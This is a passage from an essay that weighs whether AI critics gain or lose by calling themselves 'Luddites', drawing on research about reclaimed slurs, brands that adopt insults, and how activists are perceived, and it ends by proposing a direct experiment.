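| Another gay man | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| A straight man | 6.3 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

These large differences are to be expected, because the men were comparing their own jokes with other people's abuse. The second study also turned away 235 of 340 volunteers because they had not experienced all three situations. It therefore included only men who had already chosen to use the word about themselves, and its results don't reflect the views of men who hated the idea.

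A critic of AI faces a different choice, between claiming the name "Luddite" and rejecting it. Cheng, Whitson and Wang (2025) compared these two responses to slurs in *I am, I am not*. Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026) describes their seven studies. In one, participants imagined seeing a post in which a Latino man either called himself by a slur or said that it didn't apply to him. In another, participants thought they were chatting online with a woman called Minji, who mentioned her blog, whose title either claimed or rejected a slur against Asians. They then said whether Minji should lead a task they were about to do in pairs.

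Observers thought the slur less negative when its target had claimed it than when the target had rejected it. But they liked the target less for claiming it, and were less willing to hire, promote or support that person as a leader. One study used an invented slur for an invented ethnic group and found the same pattern, so the results don't depend on feelings about a particular word. The penalty came mainly from observers who thought existing social hierarchies were fair.

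If "Luddite" works in the same way, Sadowski and Merchant help other critics by taking the name but hurt themselves somewhat. The harm is probably small, since Merchant sells books about Luddites and Sadowski, a university lecturer, can annoy people who admire technology companies without much consequence. It would be greater for a young engineer looking for work, or for PauseAI's volunteers, who spend much of their time trying to persuade legislators. Critics on each side may have accepted or refused the name because doing so suited their own position.

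Cheng and colleagues' comparison, at least as Kellogg Insight describes it, did not include a target who ignored the slur. Targets fared better when they rejected the word than when they claimed it, but they might have fared better still by saying nothing.

### When an insult is easy to adopt

Unlike these slurs, "Luddite" refers to an opinion, which people can change or keep quiet. Research on companies may therefore be more relevant. *Bunch of jerks* (Du, Zhou and Cutright, 2025) studied brands that adopted insults word for word. The title is what a critic called the players of the Carolina Hurricanes, an ice hockey team, for celebrating too much. The team printed the phrase on a shirt, which became the bestselling item in its history.

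The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *'Bunch of jerks'* reports experiments with thousands of participants in which brands that adopted an insult seemed confident and funny, and people became more interested in them. The benefit appeared only when people thought the insult was unjustified and fairly harmless. When a company had let its customers down, adopting the insult could backfire. LeBron James similarly adopted "shut up and dribble", the phrase that the Free Beacon's editors later used on Amodei.

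This suggests that calling oneself a Luddite works best for critics whom the label fits least. When a man who has lived on Soylent and written a book about the iPhone calls himself a Luddite, readers will see the joke. Debora Juarez, the Seattle council member who would stop AI development entirely if she could, might just seem to be admitting that the label is accurate. PauseAI is somewhere in between, since it does want to stop something.

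In *Reclamation*, the philosopher Mihaela Popa-Wyatt reaches a compatible conclusion from the history of slurs. She notes that adopting a label has not worked where people think the contempt is justified, as with "Nazi", or where the group seems too weak. A group doesn't have to be oppressed to try, she adds, citing Donald Trump's supporters, who adopted "deplorables". She distinguishes three levels of success: individuals use the word about themselves, a group rallies around it, and outsiders accept the new meaning.

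Luddites have reached the second level, with campus clubs and a summer festival. They are far from the third, since NPR still introduced the term in 2026 as a handy word for mocking people. But Galinsky's experiments suggest that people adopt an insult more readily when they see their group as powerful, so the spread of data center moratoriums in 2026 may encourage more critics of AI to take the name.

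Reclaiming an insult may also change how outsiders respond to it. Petrova (2026), in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*, reports that hearing gay people's reclaimed slurs made some heterosexual listeners less sensitive to such language. Bianchi and colleagues had left outsiders' reactions for later research. The danger is smaller for "Luddite", because people don't face violence for disliking chatbots. Still, if critics of AI keep cheerfully calling themselves Luddites, their opponents may feel freer to use the word too.

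### Experiments on unpopular activists

The other relevant research is about the people who deliver a message. Nadia Bashir, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues published *The Ironic Impact of Activists* in 2013. They first studied how people pictured activists. In one survey, 228 Americans described typical feminists and environmentalists in "overwhelmingly negative" terms, according to Pacific Standard's *Environmentalism?*. A study of 62 undergraduates found that they would rather befriend activists who raised money or organized social events than those who staged protest rallies.

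Bashir's team then tested whether this dislike affected how people responded to the message. They gave 140 Americans the same article about climate change and the need to live more sustainably, but varied the profile they saw for its author. In one profile he organized rallies outside chemical research labs, in another he organized social events to raise money, and the third didn't mention activism. Readers who thought the rally organizer had written it were less motivated to recycle or make other such changes than readers in the other two groups.

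A parallel study used an article on women's rights. In the profiles Priceonomics quotes, the neutral feminist spends her free weekends watching television and sitting in coffee shops. *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014) reports that students who read about the more militant feminist saw more of the stereotypical traits in her, and this statistically accounted for their weaker intentions. In the environmental study, readers also didn't want to associate with the author. Bashir's team tested whether readers found the activists too different from themselves or felt judged by them, but neither explained the results.

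These findings give some support to PauseAI's description of itself. A campaigner who comes across as an ordinary gadget lover may lose fewer readers than one who fits the stereotype. But as far as the published summaries show, the fundraiser did no better than the author whose profile mentioned no activism.

Bashir's experiments also contradict PauseAI's FAQ, which says there is "no evidence" that protest backfires unless it is violent. The rally organizers in the experiments were not violent, but they still put readers off. PauseAI could reply that a rally reaches people who would never have read the article. That may well be true, and the experiments could not have detected it, because every participant was given the article. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

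Attitudes to activists also change. Bashir told Priceonomics that the results might have been different in the 1960s. Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel compared activists from advantaged and disadvantaged groups in a 2023 paper, and SPSP, an association of social psychologists, concludes from it that stereotypes of activists vary and are sometimes positive. People may view a farmer who opposes a data center more favorably than a student who does, whether or not either is called a Luddite.

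### The missing experiment

None of these studies used "Luddite", "doomer" or "decel". The research on slurs concerned groups that most people cannot choose to join or leave. Du and colleagues studied businesses, and Bashir's team mostly varied what activists did rather than what they called themselves. Together, the studies make it plausible that taking the name weakens the insult and loses the speaker some goodwill, but their results can't be used to estimate the size of either effect.

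Researchers could easily run a direct test of how taking or refusing the name affects readers. They could give everyone the same argument for pausing data center construction and change one sentence, so that its author says "I'm a Luddite", says "I'm not a Luddite", or says neither. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions, they would need about 400 readers for each, or 1,200 in all. They should ask readers about the pause as well as about the author, because people sometimes accept an argument from someone they dislike.
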